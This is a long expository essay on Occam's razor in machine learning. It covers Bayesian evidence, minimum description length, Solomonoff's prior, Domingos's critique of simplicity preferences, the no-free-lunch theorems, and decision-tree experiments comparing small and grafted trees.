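The same 250 spins can be evidence for or against bias, depending on what "biased" means, but they are never strong evidence for it. The 56% prior is the one most favourable to bias, and *Bayesian Methods in Cosmology* (2017) describes odds of 6 to 1 from such a prior as only weak evidence against a fair coin.

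MacKay replies that two classes with the same parameters and different priors are different hypotheses, which a Bayesian can also compare by their evidence. Simplicity in this sense is therefore a property of a model class together with its prior, not of an individual model, and a parameter count does not measure it. For example, the sine curves y = sin(αx) have only one parameter but can match any labels. If a learner spreads its prior evenly over the 1,024 values of α that produce the 1,024 possible labellings of ten points, each labelling has probability 1/1,024. The evidence is then the same as for labels chosen by tossing a fair coin, even though one of the curves fits the data perfectly.

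### A running score

The marginal likelihood also measures how well a model predicts the data one item at a time, because the probability of a whole sequence is the probability of the first item, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. For the flexible coin model with a uniform prior, the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). This is 1/2 before any tosses and 2/3 after a single head, while the fair-coin model always gives 1/2. If the coin is fair, the flexible model tends to assign the data a lower probability, especially in the early tosses, when a few results can move its predictions far from 1/2.

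This makes the evidence a measure of prediction on new data, but not quite the one a user of the finished model wants. MacKay contrasts it with cross-validation, which measures only how well a class predicts the last item after seeing all the others. The evidence also includes the poor early predictions. Suppose a coin lands heads 510 times in 1,000. If the flexible class has a uniform prior over the probability of heads, the evidence favours the fair coin by about 21 to 1. Yet the flexible class now predicts heads with a probability of about 0.51, almost the same as the fair coin's 0.5. A large difference in evidence can therefore go with a negligible difference in true error.

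### Counting bits

Data compression gives nearly the same result. The ideal code for a data set with probability P uses −log₂P bits, so more probable data sets have shorter codes. The sequence with six heads takes 10 bits under the fair coin and 11.2 under the flexible class with a uniform prior. A sequence with nine heads takes only 6.8 bits under the flexible class.

*Minimum description length*, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. Its oldest form is the *two-part code*. For a model H and data D, the learner minimises

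L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the model and L(D | H) is the number needed to write down the data with the model's help, which for a curve means writing down its errors.

The earlier choice between a line and a cubic for four noisy points shows how these methods weigh fit against simplicity. If the noise is normally distributed, with the same average squared size of 0.5, each unit of summed squared error adds 1.44 bits to the code. The line's summed error of 1.8 adds 2.6 bits, while the cubic fits perfectly and adds none. But the cubic has two more coefficients, which take 20 bits in a code that uses 10 bits for each, so the line's total code is about 17 bits shorter. If the cubic were the true rule, the best line's errors would take about 0.38 more bits than the cubic's for each new point, and the cubic would have the shorter code after fifty-odd points.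 The preference for simplicity weakens as the data accumulate, as in structural risk minimisation.

Here, simplicity means that a single model has a short description. The model's probabilities determine how many bits are needed to encode the data, but nothing determines how many are needed to encode the model itself. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004), calls this the crude version of the principle and warns that it is "in danger of becoming arbitrary", because the same model can have a long description in one code and a short one in another.

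Refined minimum description length needs no separate code for the model. For every possible data set, the statistician finds the probability given by the best-fitting model in the class, then adds up these probabilities. For ten tosses, the total is 1 for the fair coin and 4.66 for the flexible coin, so ten tosses can tell apart roughly four or five different coins. The logarithm of this total, 2.2 bits for the flexible coin, is the *parametric complexity* of the class. The method adds it to the number of bits needed to encode the data under the best-fitting model. With six heads, the flexible class needs 9.7 + 2.2 = 11.9 bits, so the method prefers the fair coin, which needs 10. With nine heads, the flexible class needs only 6.9 bits and is preferred. The Bayesian method prefers the same model in both cases, but this calculation needs no prior on the bias.

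Model classes with the same number of parameters can differ in parametric complexity. Grünwald describes a comparison of two laws from psychophysics that relate a physical quantity, such as light intensity, to how strong it seems. Stevens's law is y = axᵇ and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b). Researchers generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to them. Stevens's law still fitted better in 67% of the trials. It can fit more patterns, so its parametric complexity is much larger.

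MacKay sees no advantage in description length over computing the evidence directly, since any code length corresponds to a probability. Grünwald disagrees that the two are the same, because the refined code guards against the worst case over all data sets and does not require anyone to believe that one of the models is true. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) presents the modern theory as an extension of Bayesian methods that replaces priors with more general "luckiness functions".

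Neither code is easy to use on a large neural network. A two-part code, for example, would have to round off and write down millions of weights one by one. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead use a running score like the one for the coin. They train a network on successive portions of the data and count the bits needed to encode each new portion's labels under the network trained so far. They then subtract the bits needed under the final network to get the excess. They prove that, when the final network fits its data almost perfectly, the expected excess is an upper limit on the description length of its weights. On two standard sets of small labelled photographs, the excess tracked the generalisation error with a correlation above 0.9. They also note that researchers debate whether Occam's razor applies to networks with far more weights than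 examples.

### The shortest program

The most general code is a general-purpose programming language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line loop prints it. The second records fair coin tosses, and the shortest program for it almost certainly has to contain the whole string. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones, so it can be described in roughly 7,200 bits. Most strings are like the coin tosses. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs.

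In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a prior. Each program p gets the weight

2^(−length of p in bits)

and the learner predicts the next symbol by adding up the weights of all programs whose output begins with the data so far, and comparing those that continue in each way. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at or below 1.) Suppose the data are 0001 repeated many times. One program repeats the pattern for ever. A rival repeats it a thousand times and then prints only ones. If the rival needs 15 more bits to state when to switch, it starts with about 33,000 times less weight, and until the switch the data can't reduce its weight any further.

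If some computable process produces the data, the total expected prediction error of a learner using Solomonoff's prior stays below a limit, even over an endless sequence. The limit depends on the length of the shortest program for that process. However, nobody can carry out the method exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every string.

The *invariance theorem* is supposed to remove the worry about which language to use. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

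|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where K_A and K_B are the complexities in the two languages. The reason is that a program in A can consist of an interpreter for B followed by the shortest program in B, so c need be no larger than the longer of the two interpreters. For a very long string the choice of language hardly matters, because c stays the same while the string grows.

The theorem sets no limit on c across all pairs of languages, and it doesn't guarantee that two languages rank hypotheses in the same order. If c is 1,000 bits, one hypothesis can take 200 bits in A and 900 in B while its rival takes 900 in A and 200 in B. Solomonoff's prior would then favour the first hypothesis by a factor of 2⁷⁰⁰ in A and the second by the same factor in B. Grünwald gives this as a reason the ideal method is unusable on small samples, where a preference for simplicity matters most.

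### Does the language decide the answer?

The philosopher Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, calls the invariance theorem "scant comfort", because someone who wants a complicated theory to count as simple can search for a language in which it does. He adds that the data reach the learner already encoded. One device might record whether an object is green or blue, and another whether it is "grue", meaning green up to some date and blue afterwards. A series of objects that stay green is constant in the first record and changes midway in the second. The invariance theorem still applies, since a program that translates one record into the other needs little more than the date. But those few bits are the whole difference in length between "always green" and "always grue", so even a small constant can reverse the preference.

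Grünwald replies that nobody has to allow arbitrary codes. Refined minimum description length specifies the code for a class, and rewriting the class with different parameters leaves the result unchanged. This reply works for the coin and for Stevens's and Fechner's laws. It weakens when a learner compares infinitely many classes, or has to decide how to divide one large class into simpler parts. Grünwald concedes that different divisions may be equally justified and lead to different conclusions from small samples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that such invariance results only partly answer the charge.

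The choice of language determines which models are simple, but only a few models can be simple in any one language. Grünwald points out in *Lucky Ockham*, the slides for a 2012 talk, that whatever prior a learner adopts, at most one model in 2ᴷ can have a code at least K bits shorter than it would under a uniform prior. A learner can give any chosen parabola a short code, but it can't give parabolas in general shorter codes than straight lines without adopting a prior that some other prior beats on every data set.

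### Is the argument circular?

The most direct Bayesian defence of the razor is to give simple theories a higher prior probability, as Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed. Jeffreys assigned a prior of 2⁻ᵏ to a law written as a differential equation, where k is the sum of its order, its degree and the sizes of its coefficients. Kelly objects that this does not explain the preference for simplicity, because the same kind of argument could defend any other bias.

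MacKay's argument starts from equal odds between theories, but Kelly argues that this choice itself favours the simpler one. In Kelly's stripped-down version of the argument, theory S can be true in only one way and theory C in k different ways. Each theory gets a probability of one half, and C's half is divided evenly among its k versions. If the data rule out everything except S and one version of C, S leads by k to 1. Kelly objects that S leads only because the surviving version of C started with k times less probability. If every version, including S, had started equal, the two would be tied. Giving the theories equal probabilities makes the probabilities of their versions unequal, and the rules of probability don't determine which should be equal.

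Kelly is right about the arithmetic, but starting every version equal is also a strong assumption. With k = 1,000, it gives S a prior probability of about 0.1%. The assumption is even stronger in the coin problem, where a uniform prior over all biases gives an exactly fair coin a probability of zero, which no number of tosses can raise. Anyone who considers a fair coin a serious possibility must give it a nonzero prior probability, and the Occam factor follows from that. But that choice is a judgement about coins, and MacKay accepts the need for such judgements when he writes that there is no inference without assumptions.

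Grünwald defends the prior as a bet rather than a belief. If a learner mixes the predictions of many models and gives one of them weight W, the mixture assigns any data at least W times the probability that model does. The mixture's code for the data is therefore at most log₂(1/W) bits longer than that model's. For example, a person who gives two weather forecasters equal weight will lose at most one bit in total to the better one, even over a lifetime of forecasts. This holds for every sequence of weather, without assuming that the truth has a short description. A learner who gives high weight to simple models does very well if one of them predicts well, and otherwise loses at most a known number of bits to the best model.

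This bet answers the objection that the method assumes a simple world. It does not justify betting on simple models in particular, since a bet on Shalizi's prime-numbered rules would have the same guarantee. The fact that every reasonable prior eventually leads to the truth does not justify it either. Kelly compares that defence to crediting a flat tyre with getting someone to work because they can repair the tyre.

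Kelly's justification of Occam's razor does not use priors. He asks which method reaches the truth with the fewest changes of mind. Data can show that a curve bends but can never prove that it is straight, because a smaller bend might still appear. A learner who starts with a line has to switch to a curve at most once, when a bend appears. One who starts with a curve may have to switch to the line and then back again. The argument supports trying classes with fewer parameters first. Kelly thinks it fails for arbitrary computer programs, where he considers the razor dubious anyway.

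### Spread-out predictions and long descriptions

The Occam factor and description length can rank models differently. "The coin has some unknown bias" is a short statement, but it spreads its predictions widely. The physicist E. T. Jaynes described the opposite extreme, the "Sure Thing" hypothesis that the data would be exactly what they turned out to be. It has no free parameters and gives the data a probability of 1, so after any ten tosses its likelihood is 1,024 times that of a fair coin. MacKay argues that it belongs to a family of 1,024 such hypotheses, one for each sequence, and deserves only a tiny share of the prior. If the family's prior probability is divided equally, each hypothesis gets 1/1,024 of it, which cancels the advantage.

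That correction has to come from the prior over hypotheses, because the evidence alone does not supply it. MacKay notes that weighting hypotheses by program length, as some researchers did for theories about the geometry of ancient stone circles, would add a separate Occam's razor. He leaves it out of his own analysis because he expects the evidence to dominate once there are enough data. The Bayesian razor therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the everyday one, which is that, for a stated prior, the evidence automatically penalises flexibility the data did not need.

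The Bayesian penalty on complexity depends on how widely a model class spreads its predictions, so a class with many parameters can avoid most of it if its prior already concentrates on plausible patterns. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a related point in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), a published exchange with MacKay. He writes that he almost always wishes he were fitting a bigger model than the one he is using, and that bigger models need bigger prior distributions.

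## What did Domingos object to, and was he right?

In the 1990s, many data miners, who searched large databases for useful patterns, built their programs to prefer small models and cited Occam's razor as the reason. Domingos (1998), in *Occam's Two Razors*, argued that they were confusing two claims, one sound and one false. According to Abbott Analytics' *In Praise of Simpler Models* (2006), his conference talk on the paper had a usually calm audience yelling. A longer journal article followed in 1999.

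### Two razors

Both claims are about individual models, and in both, a simple model is one with a short description, such as few rules or few coefficients.

- The first razor compares two models with the same true error and picks the simpler one "because simplicity is desirable in itself".
- The second razor compares two models with the same training error and picks the simpler one "because it is likely to have lower generalization error", which is Domingos's term for true error.

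Machine Learning Mastery, a tutorial website, reproduces his verdict that the first is "largely uncontroversial" while the second, "taken literally, is false".

Suppose the mango shopper has a rule with three conditions and another with forty. If she knows that both get 10% of new mangoes wrong, she loses no accuracy by using the short one, which she can remember and explain. If she knows only that both fit the mangoes she has already tasted, then by the second razor she should expect the short one to predict new mangoes better, but that expectation can be wrong.

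In practice she knows only the rules' test errors, not their true errors. If the short rule misjudges 20 of 200 test mangoes and the long rule 18, the difference could easily be due to chance, since each error rate typically varies by about two percentage points from one test set to another. She can reasonably choose the short rule without believing that shortness improves accuracy.

Domingos regards the first razor as a preference for models that people can understand. Short models are often easier to understand, but not always. A single condition on a weighted sum of forty blood measurements takes one line to write, but a doctor may find it harder to follow than ten conditions about familiar symptoms. Someone who needs a comprehensible model should therefore look for comprehensibility directly and decide how much accuracy to give up for it. In 1997, Domingos had published a method for reducing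 this loss of accuracy. It trains many models, uses their votes to label extra artificial examples, and then learns a single set of rules from the enlarged data.

### The proofs that people cited

The best-known theoretical support for the second razor was the guarantee for small model classes. In the 1999 article, which Sterkenburg quotes, Domingos objected that this guarantee applies only when the learner picks a small set of models before seeing the data and "by good fortune" one of them fits. He wrote that the theory gives "no guidance as to how to select" the set.

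The guarantee can even favour the more complicated of two models. With both tolerances at 5%, a single rule that the shopper wrote down in advance needs 60 examples, and a rule picked from a list of about a million needs 338, regardless of their lengths. If a long rule written in advance and a short rule picked from the list both fit 100 mangoes perfectly, the guarantee covers only the long one.

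Other defenders of the razor appealed to capacity. Domingos replied with the example of sine curves, which have high capacity despite having only one parameter. A model with many parameters can also have low capacity. In lecture slides, Yaser Abu-Mostafa gives the support vector machine as a model that looks complex but is "one of few". It computes many extra features from each input and draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. The boundary may need thousands of coefficients, but few boundaries leave a wide gap, so a random labelling of the data would seldom allow one.

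The argument from compression depends on the choice of language, as Kelly objected. Domingos makes the same point in slides on common mistakes about machine learning, noting that one "can make preferred hypotheses shorter".

These objections show that the usual proofs don't support the second razor. They leave open why learners that build large models so often overfit.

### Overfitting through search

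Domingos's explanation is that learners overfit when they compare many candidates and keep the best. Suppose each of several classifiers labels mangoes by flipping a coin. All of them have a true error of 50%, and all are equally simple. On 20 training examples, a single one gets 16 or more right with probability 6,196/1,048,576, or 0.0059. If a learner tries k of them, the chance that at least one does so well is

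1 − (1 − 0.0059)ᵏ

| Classifiers compared | Median best score out of 20 | Chance that the best gets 16 or more | True error of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0059 | 50% |
| 10 | 13 | 0.06 | 50% |
| 100 | 15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 17 | 0.997 | 50% |

With 1,000 candidates, the learner will usually find a useless classifier with a training error of about 15%. A penalty on complexity would not help, because the candidates are equally complex. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Domingos applies it to mutual funds. If each of 1,000 funds has an even chance of beating the market in any year, the chance that at least one beats it ten years in a row is about 62%.

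More complex models usually come from more search, which helps to explain why people blame complexity for overfitting. A learner that builds a rule one condition at a time from 1,000 yes-or-no features has 2,000 options for the first condition (require or forbid each feature), 1,998 for the second and 1,996 for the third, so a longer rule is the result of more comparisons. But a learner that tries ten models from an enormous class has fewer chances to find one that fits the training data by luck than a learner that tries every model in a class of a thousand.

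Domingos (2000), in *Beyond Occam's Razor*, says that methods that penalise complexity in effect treat the learner as if it had searched its whole class, and so penalise large classes too heavily. The learner that adds one condition at a time makes 5,994 comparisons to reach a three-condition rule, but there are about 1.3 billion rules of that length or shorter. A penalty based on the size of the class is as large as if the learner had compared them all.

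### Scoring a model by how the learner found it

Domingos (1998) turned this explanation into a method in *A Process-Oriented Heuristic for Model Selection*, which contrasts three ways of avoiding overfitting. Data-oriented methods test models on examples that the learner has not used, representation-oriented methods penalise complexity, and his own *process-oriented evaluation* estimates a model's true error from the search that led to it. When a learner has compared many candidates, the one it selects is likely to do worse on new data than its training error suggests, so the estimate of its error should be raised to account for the search.

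He accepted the odd consequence that the same model can have different expected errors depending on how someone found it. An example in Abu-Mostafa's slides makes this less odd. A stranger writes to you before each of five football games, predicts the winner correctly every time, then asks for $50 for the next prediction. You don't know that the stranger wrote to 32 people, covering every possible sequence of five results, so one of them was bound to see a perfect record. The five correct predictions are therefore no evidence of skill, though they would be some evidence if the stranger had written only to you.

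Domingos tested process-oriented evaluation on CN2, a program that learns if–then rules. The modified version produced simpler models and was more accurate than the standard one on a large majority of the data sets. In artificial problems it seemed to help most when there were many features, which fits the explanation because each added feature gives the learner more conditions to try. A follow-up, *Process-oriented evaluation* (Domingos, 1999), replaced two artificial assumptions with a simple formula, matched the accuracy of the first version and made the models smaller still. Accuracy and small size improved together even though the method did not reward small size, so anyone who looked only at the results could have credited them to Occam's razor. Both trials used a single kind of learner, so they show that the method can work for rules but provide little evidence about other models.

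### Where counting candidates falls short

The number of candidates is not enough to predict how badly a learner will overfit. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 classifiers have a true accuracy of 90% and the other 900 guess at random. On 20 examples, about twelve of the good ones will get everything right, while the chance that any of the random guessers does so is under 0.1%. The learner will almost certainly choose a good classifier, with a training error of zero and a true error of 10%. The gap between the two is 10 percentage points, instead of about 35 in the last row of the table, even though the candidates are just as numerous and just as simple.

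Scheffer and Joachims (1999), in *Expected Error Analysis for Model Selection*, built this into their analysis. They derived the expected true error of the best-fitting model from the distribution of error rates among the candidate models, which they estimated from the data. Their method predicted learning curves precisely in experiments on decision trees and on sorting a large collection of texts.

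A learner that doesn't search is a harder case for the search account. Domingos describes a classifier that answers "yes" only to inputs identical to a "yes" example in the training data. It can memorise hundreds of examples with no training error, but it gets every new input whose correct answer is "yes" wrong, even if the data contain no noise. The learner builds this classifier in one pass and never compares it with another, so counting candidates would give a total of one and imply that the classifier is safe.

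Detecting the problem requires counting every model the learner would have returned if the labels had been different. For 20 distinct examples that number is 2²⁰, one for each possible labelling, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the model will predict well on new inputs. The same correction applies to the learner that adds one condition at a time. It chose which second conditions to try after seeing which first condition fitted best, so different labels would have led it to different candidates. The figure of 5,994 leaves those candidates out, which makes it too low to use in a guarantee.

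The number of models a learner could return is one measure of its capacity. If a learner compares a fixed list of ten classifiers, its class has ten members and the ordinary bound for finite classes applies. Domingos's explanation therefore conflicts with the claim that long models overfit, but it is close to the claim that high-capacity learners overfit. He adds that the relevant class is the one the learner actually explores, which may be much smaller than the one its designer defined.

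### No free lunch

Domingos also argued that no general preference for simple models could be correct. He relied on what are now called the *no-free-lunch theorems*, by Cullen Schaffer (1994), who called his result a conservation law, and David Wolpert (1996).

Suppose the shopper records only whether each mango is soft or hard and brown or green. She has tasted a soft, brown mango, which was good, and a hard, green one, which was bad. She has not tasted the other two types. Four rules fit her experience. The table shows the mistakes that two of them would make on the untasted types, depending on which of the four is true.

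| True rule for a good mango | Soft, green mango | Hard, brown mango | Mistakes by "soft" | Mistakes by "soft and brown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft and brown | bad | bad | 1 | 0 |
| Soft | good | bad | 0 | 1 |
| Brown | bad | good | 2 | 1 |
| Soft or brown | good | good | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | | 1 | 1 |

The rule "soft" uses one feature and "soft and brown" uses two, but all four rules do equally well on average, because each untasted type is good under exactly half of them. The same holds for any number of features. Domingos concluded that for every domain where a simpler model is more accurate, "there exists a domain where the reverse is true".

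More data doesn't remove the difficulty. With 100 yes-or-no features there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and a million examples leave almost all of them unlabelled. Mingard and colleagues tested a small case with seven features, which give 128 possible inputs. They showed a learner the labels of 64 inputs and had it pick at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit those labels. It did no better than chance on the other 64.

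If the theorems gave a reason not to prefer simple models, they would give an equally good reason not to prefer models that fit the data. Averaged over all four possible true rules, a model that gets both tasted mangoes wrong makes one mistake on the untasted types, the same as a model that gets both right.

### Real problems are not a random draw

R. Bharat Rao, Diana Gordon and William Spears replied to Schaffer in 1995. They agreed that his law is true, but pointed out that it adds up a learner's performance over all possible true rules without weighting each rule by its probability. The sum matters only if all rules are equally likely, and there is no reason to think they are.

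The reply makes learning possible again, but it does not yet justify the second razor. Suppose the true rule is "soft" with probability 60%, "soft and brown" with 20%, and each of the others with 10%. The rule "soft" then averages 0.5 mistakes and "soft and brown" averages 0.9. Swapping the first two probabilities would also swap these averages. A defender of the simpler rule therefore has to show that the real probabilities favour it.

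Preferring simple rules may not reduce error even when the true rule is usually simple. If the two one-feature rules, "soft" and "brown", each have a probability of 40% and the two-feature rules have 10% each, a simple rule is true 80% of the time. But "soft" still averages one mistake, the same as "soft and brown", because it makes no mistakes when it is true but gets both untasted types wrong when "brown" is true. Preferring simple models reduces error only if the simple models that fit the data mostly agree about new cases, or if there is enough data to choose between them.

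Domingos accepts that real problems are special. He writes in the 2012 article that the functions people want to learn "are not drawn uniformly from the set of all mathematically possible functions", and that very general assumptions are often enough to do well. His examples are smoothness, similar examples having similar labels, and limited complexity. Because he includes limited complexity, his position is milder than the slogan that the second razor is false. He denies that simplicity deserves preference on every problem, but allows that it may be a good assumption for many. *Reasoning and Logic*, an online discussion of the same theorems, also treats simplicity as one inductive bias among others, to be judged by how well it works. It concludes from Geoffrey Webb's experiments with decision trees that simplicity is not a particularly good bias for our world, whereas the preference for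 wide gaps between classes in support vector machines is.

### Guarantees relative to a class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald gave a different reply in 2021, which Sterkenburg develops in his paper on the razor. They distinguish a general method, which takes data and a model class as inputs, from the same method with the class already fixed. Empirical risk minimisation is a general method. Once the shopper chooses a class such as {"soft", "brown"}, it becomes a procedure that takes only data. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to that procedure, because there are always problems for which the class contains no good model.

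The general method's guarantee holds for every class of finite capacity. If "soft" is the true rule, one soft, green mango is enough to choose correctly between "soft" and "brown". If the true rule is "soft and brown", both candidates are wrong about one of the four types, and the method is guaranteed only to find the one with the lower error. This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because the method isn't guaranteed to achieve a low error in absolute terms.

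Whether such a relative guarantee is worth having depends on what a justification is for. The theory doesn't explain to a sceptic why anyone should trust the class. Sterkenburg sides with philosophers who think that people always start with beliefs they don't seriously doubt, and that the useful question is how to improve on them. Although he defends the razor and Domingos criticises it, they agree on this point, and he quotes Domingos's description of learning as "a knowledge lever" because it turns a little knowledge into a lot.

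### Using knowledge of the subject

If learning needs knowledge, a designer can supply it directly. In the 1999 article, Domingos proposed *domain constraints* as an alternative to penalising complexity. These are facts about the subject that every acceptable model must respect.

A doctor wants to predict a disease from six yes-or-no symptoms and knows that none of them ever counts against it. If a model predicts the disease for one patient, it must then also predict it for any patient with the same symptoms and one more. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, ways to assign a yes or no to the 64 combinations of symptoms, but only 7,828,354 satisfy this constraint. By the bound for finite classes, with both tolerances at 5%, the number of examples needed falls from 948 to 378.

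The constraint makes the class of models smaller without making the individual models simpler. Many of the remaining models are complicated, and it excludes some very short ones, such as "disease if there is no fever". The doctor can defend the constraint on medical grounds, so it supplies the guidance that Domingos found missing from learning theory. Like any restriction bias, it does harm if the belief behind it is false, so a designer who is less sure could instead penalise models that violate it.

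### Which razor the critique defeats

Domingos's critique succeeds against the second razor as a universal rule about individual models, but it doesn't refute a narrower version. In a given field, with its usual notation, shorter models may well be more accurate than longer ones that fit equally well. Whether they are is an empirical question, and Domingos thought the evidence from problems data miners had studied went against this version too. The evidence he cited came largely from experiments with decision trees.

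Domingos's objections don't refute Occam's razor for classes of models, because changing the description language doesn't alter a class's capacity. The razor's guarantee also limits only the gap between training error and true error, so it doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems.

Domingos himself reports an experiment that supports this version. He and Michael Pazzani generated examples with 64 yes-or-no features and labelled them with random sets of if–then rules. They compared C4.5rules, a leading rule learner that could express the truth, with naive Bayes, which treats each feature as separate evidence and can draw only a straight boundary. Averaged over 100 runs, naive Bayes was more accurate with up to 1,000 examples, even though its assumption was false. Its straight boundaries have a VC dimension of 65, whereas sets of rules can label any collection of inputs in every possible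 way. Domingos comments that "strong false assumptions can be better than weak true ones", because a learner with weak assumptions needs more data to avoid overfitting. This is very close to what we would expect from the razor about classes.

Domingos's account of search remains useful where the razor about classes gives little help. Sterkenburg admits that designers of neural networks seldom derive a class from stated assumptions. Instead, they try many designs and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. Domingos warns that held-out data can also mislead a designer who uses them for too many choices. If someone compares 1,000 classifiers that guess by coin flip on the same 20 held-out examples, the best will typically get 17 right, although its true error is 50%. The designer can detect this only by testing it on examples that played no part in the choice.

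## What happened when researchers compared small and large decision trees?

The decision-tree experiments that Domingos cited are old, but they remain the most direct tests of the second razor, because a researcher can build many trees that fit the same data equally well and count the parts of each.

A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. The mango shopper's tree might begin with "Is it soft?" and predict "bad" for every hard mango. For a soft mango, the next question is "Is it brown?", and the tree predicts "good" if the answer is yes and "bad" if it is no. Each question is a *node* and each prediction is a *leaf*, so this tree has two nodes and three leaves. Researchers usually measure a tree's size by its number of nodes, though some also count the leaves. Simplicity in these experiments is therefore a property of an individual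 model's description, as it is in the second razor.

### Building every tree that fits

An ordinary tree learner builds one tree by picking the question that best separates the examples, then repeating this within each branch. It rarely ends up with the smallest tree that fits. Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, used a massively parallel computer to build every tree that fitted the training data perfectly, except those with pointless questions, such as one that has the same answer for every training example.

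Their main problem had five yes-or-no features, A, B, X, Y and Z, which give 32 possible inputs. The true label was "yes" if X, Y and Z were all present or if A and B were both present. The smallest tree for this rule has eight nodes, because it tests A and B once each and X, Y and Z in two separate places. In each of 100 trials, the learner saw 20 of the 32 inputs and was tested on the other 12.

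On average, five-node trees made fewer mistakes than four-node trees, and seven-node trees made fewer than six-node trees. From seven nodes to 16, the error rose steadily with size. The number of trees that fitted, and the number of those that got all 12 test inputs right, help to explain this pattern.

| Nodes | Trees that fit (average) | Completely correct trees (average) | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
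| 4 | 3.3 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 27.6 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 377.0 | 17.8 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1,799.9 | 50.2 | 2.8% |
| 13 | 5,068.9 | 66.6 | 1.3% |
| 16 | 1,910.6 | 14.8 | 0.8% |

A tree with fewer than eight nodes cannot express the rule, so if it fits the 20 training examples, it must be wrong about at least one other example. From eight nodes to 13, the number of correct trees grows nearly fourfold, but the number of trees that fit the training examples grows more than thirteenfold. Beyond 13 nodes both numbers fall, and the share of fitting trees that are correct stays low.

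Murphy and Pazzani tested whether the small trees did badly only because they came from unrepresentative samples. If nearly all the training examples are "no", a tiny tree fits them and then fails on a test set full of "yes". When they discarded the 31 trials with unrepresentative samples, four-node trees still did worse than five-node trees. In another run, they made sure that the training data covered every leaf of a correct tree, and seven-node trees still beat six-node trees by a wide margin.

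They then ran 1,000 more trials and compared pairs of trees that fitted the same data. The smaller tree in a pair was more often the more accurate one, and its advantage generally grew with the difference in size. This is compatible with the dips at four and six nodes, because most of the trees that fit are much larger, so few random pairs include the smallest ones. Choosing the smallest tree also worked better than choosing a tree that was larger by a fixed number of nodes, whatever that number was.

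A learner could do better still by using the size of the smallest tree to choose what size of tree to return. When the smallest tree had six nodes, a random eight-node tree was more accurate 56% of the time and less accurate 23%. When the smallest tree had five nodes, it was the best choice, even though the true rule needs eight. So a learner that knew the correct size would not always gain by returning a tree of that size.

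The results also depended on the true rule. When it was just "A", or "A and B", the smallest trees were the most accurate. In a 1995 follow-up, Murphy found that preferring small trees worked well when the true rule was simple and preferring large trees worked well when it was complex, as the no-free-lunch theorems would lead us to expect. Murphy and Pazzani still advise a learner who knows nothing about the problem to prefer smaller trees. The learner will then often find the true rule if it is simple, while a general preference for large trees is unlikely to help even if the rule is complex, because so many large trees fit the data.

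It is possible to list every tree for a problem with five yes-or-no features, but not for a realistic one, so Esmeir and Markovitch, in *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, sampled the trees that fitted the training data in many real domains. Smaller trees were more likely to be accurate, and the correlation was statistically significant in most of the domains. This is the best evidence here for the narrower version of the second razor.

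Other researchers disputed the use of node count to measure a tree's size. *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction* (2001) uses the tree's description length in bits instead, and reports that the razor works well with this measure. Any code corresponds to a prior, so such a result may be due as much to a sensible prior as to brevity.

### Adding branches where there are no data

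Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, tested the second razor in a different way. He took trees from C4.5, a leading program of the time, and enlarged them without changing their prediction for any training example, so each became more complex but fitted the data exactly as well. If the second razor were right, the enlarged trees should usually have done worse on new data.

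He illustrates the method with ten examples that have two numerical attributes, A and B. In the three positive examples, both A and B are at most 5. The seven negative examples all have A above 5, and five of them also have B above 5. C4.5 separates the two groups with a single test, whether A is at most 5. The resulting tree also labels the region where A is at most 5 and B is above 5 as positive, although no training example lies there.

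Webb's alternative to the razor is the *similarity assumption*, that similar objects probably belong to the same class. A new case in the empty region resembles three positive examples in its value of A and five negative examples in its value of B. He scores each possible label with the formula

(P + 1) / (T + 2)

where T is the number of similar training examples and P is the number of those that have the label. "Positive" scores 4/5, or 0.80, and "negative" scores 6/7, or about 0.86. His program therefore adds a question about B and labels the region negative. He later called this *grafting*.

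He tried it on 13 public data sets, most of them medical. He split each one at random 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. He grafted branches onto both C4.5's full trees and its pruned trees, from which the program had already cut weakly supported branches, so there were 26 comparisons.

The grafted trees typically had about 50% more nodes. They were significantly more accurate in 15 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two. Both losses were on the same thyroid data, where accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.46%. The gains were also small, averaging about 0.7 percentage points for full trees and 0.4 for pruned ones, with a maximum of 1.6 on a set of heart disease records. The significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 100 splits of a data set reuse the same examples and three of the data sets contain the same cases with different labels.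 But the grafted trees had a higher average accuracy on 12 of the 13 data sets.

Webb's figures for the Pima diabetes data show how little the size of a tree reveals about its accuracy.

| Tree | Average number of nodes | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 164.8 | 70.2% |
| Full, then grafted | 238.8 | 71.3% |
| Pruned | 112.0 | 72.2% |
| Pruned, then grafted | 163.9 | 72.8% |

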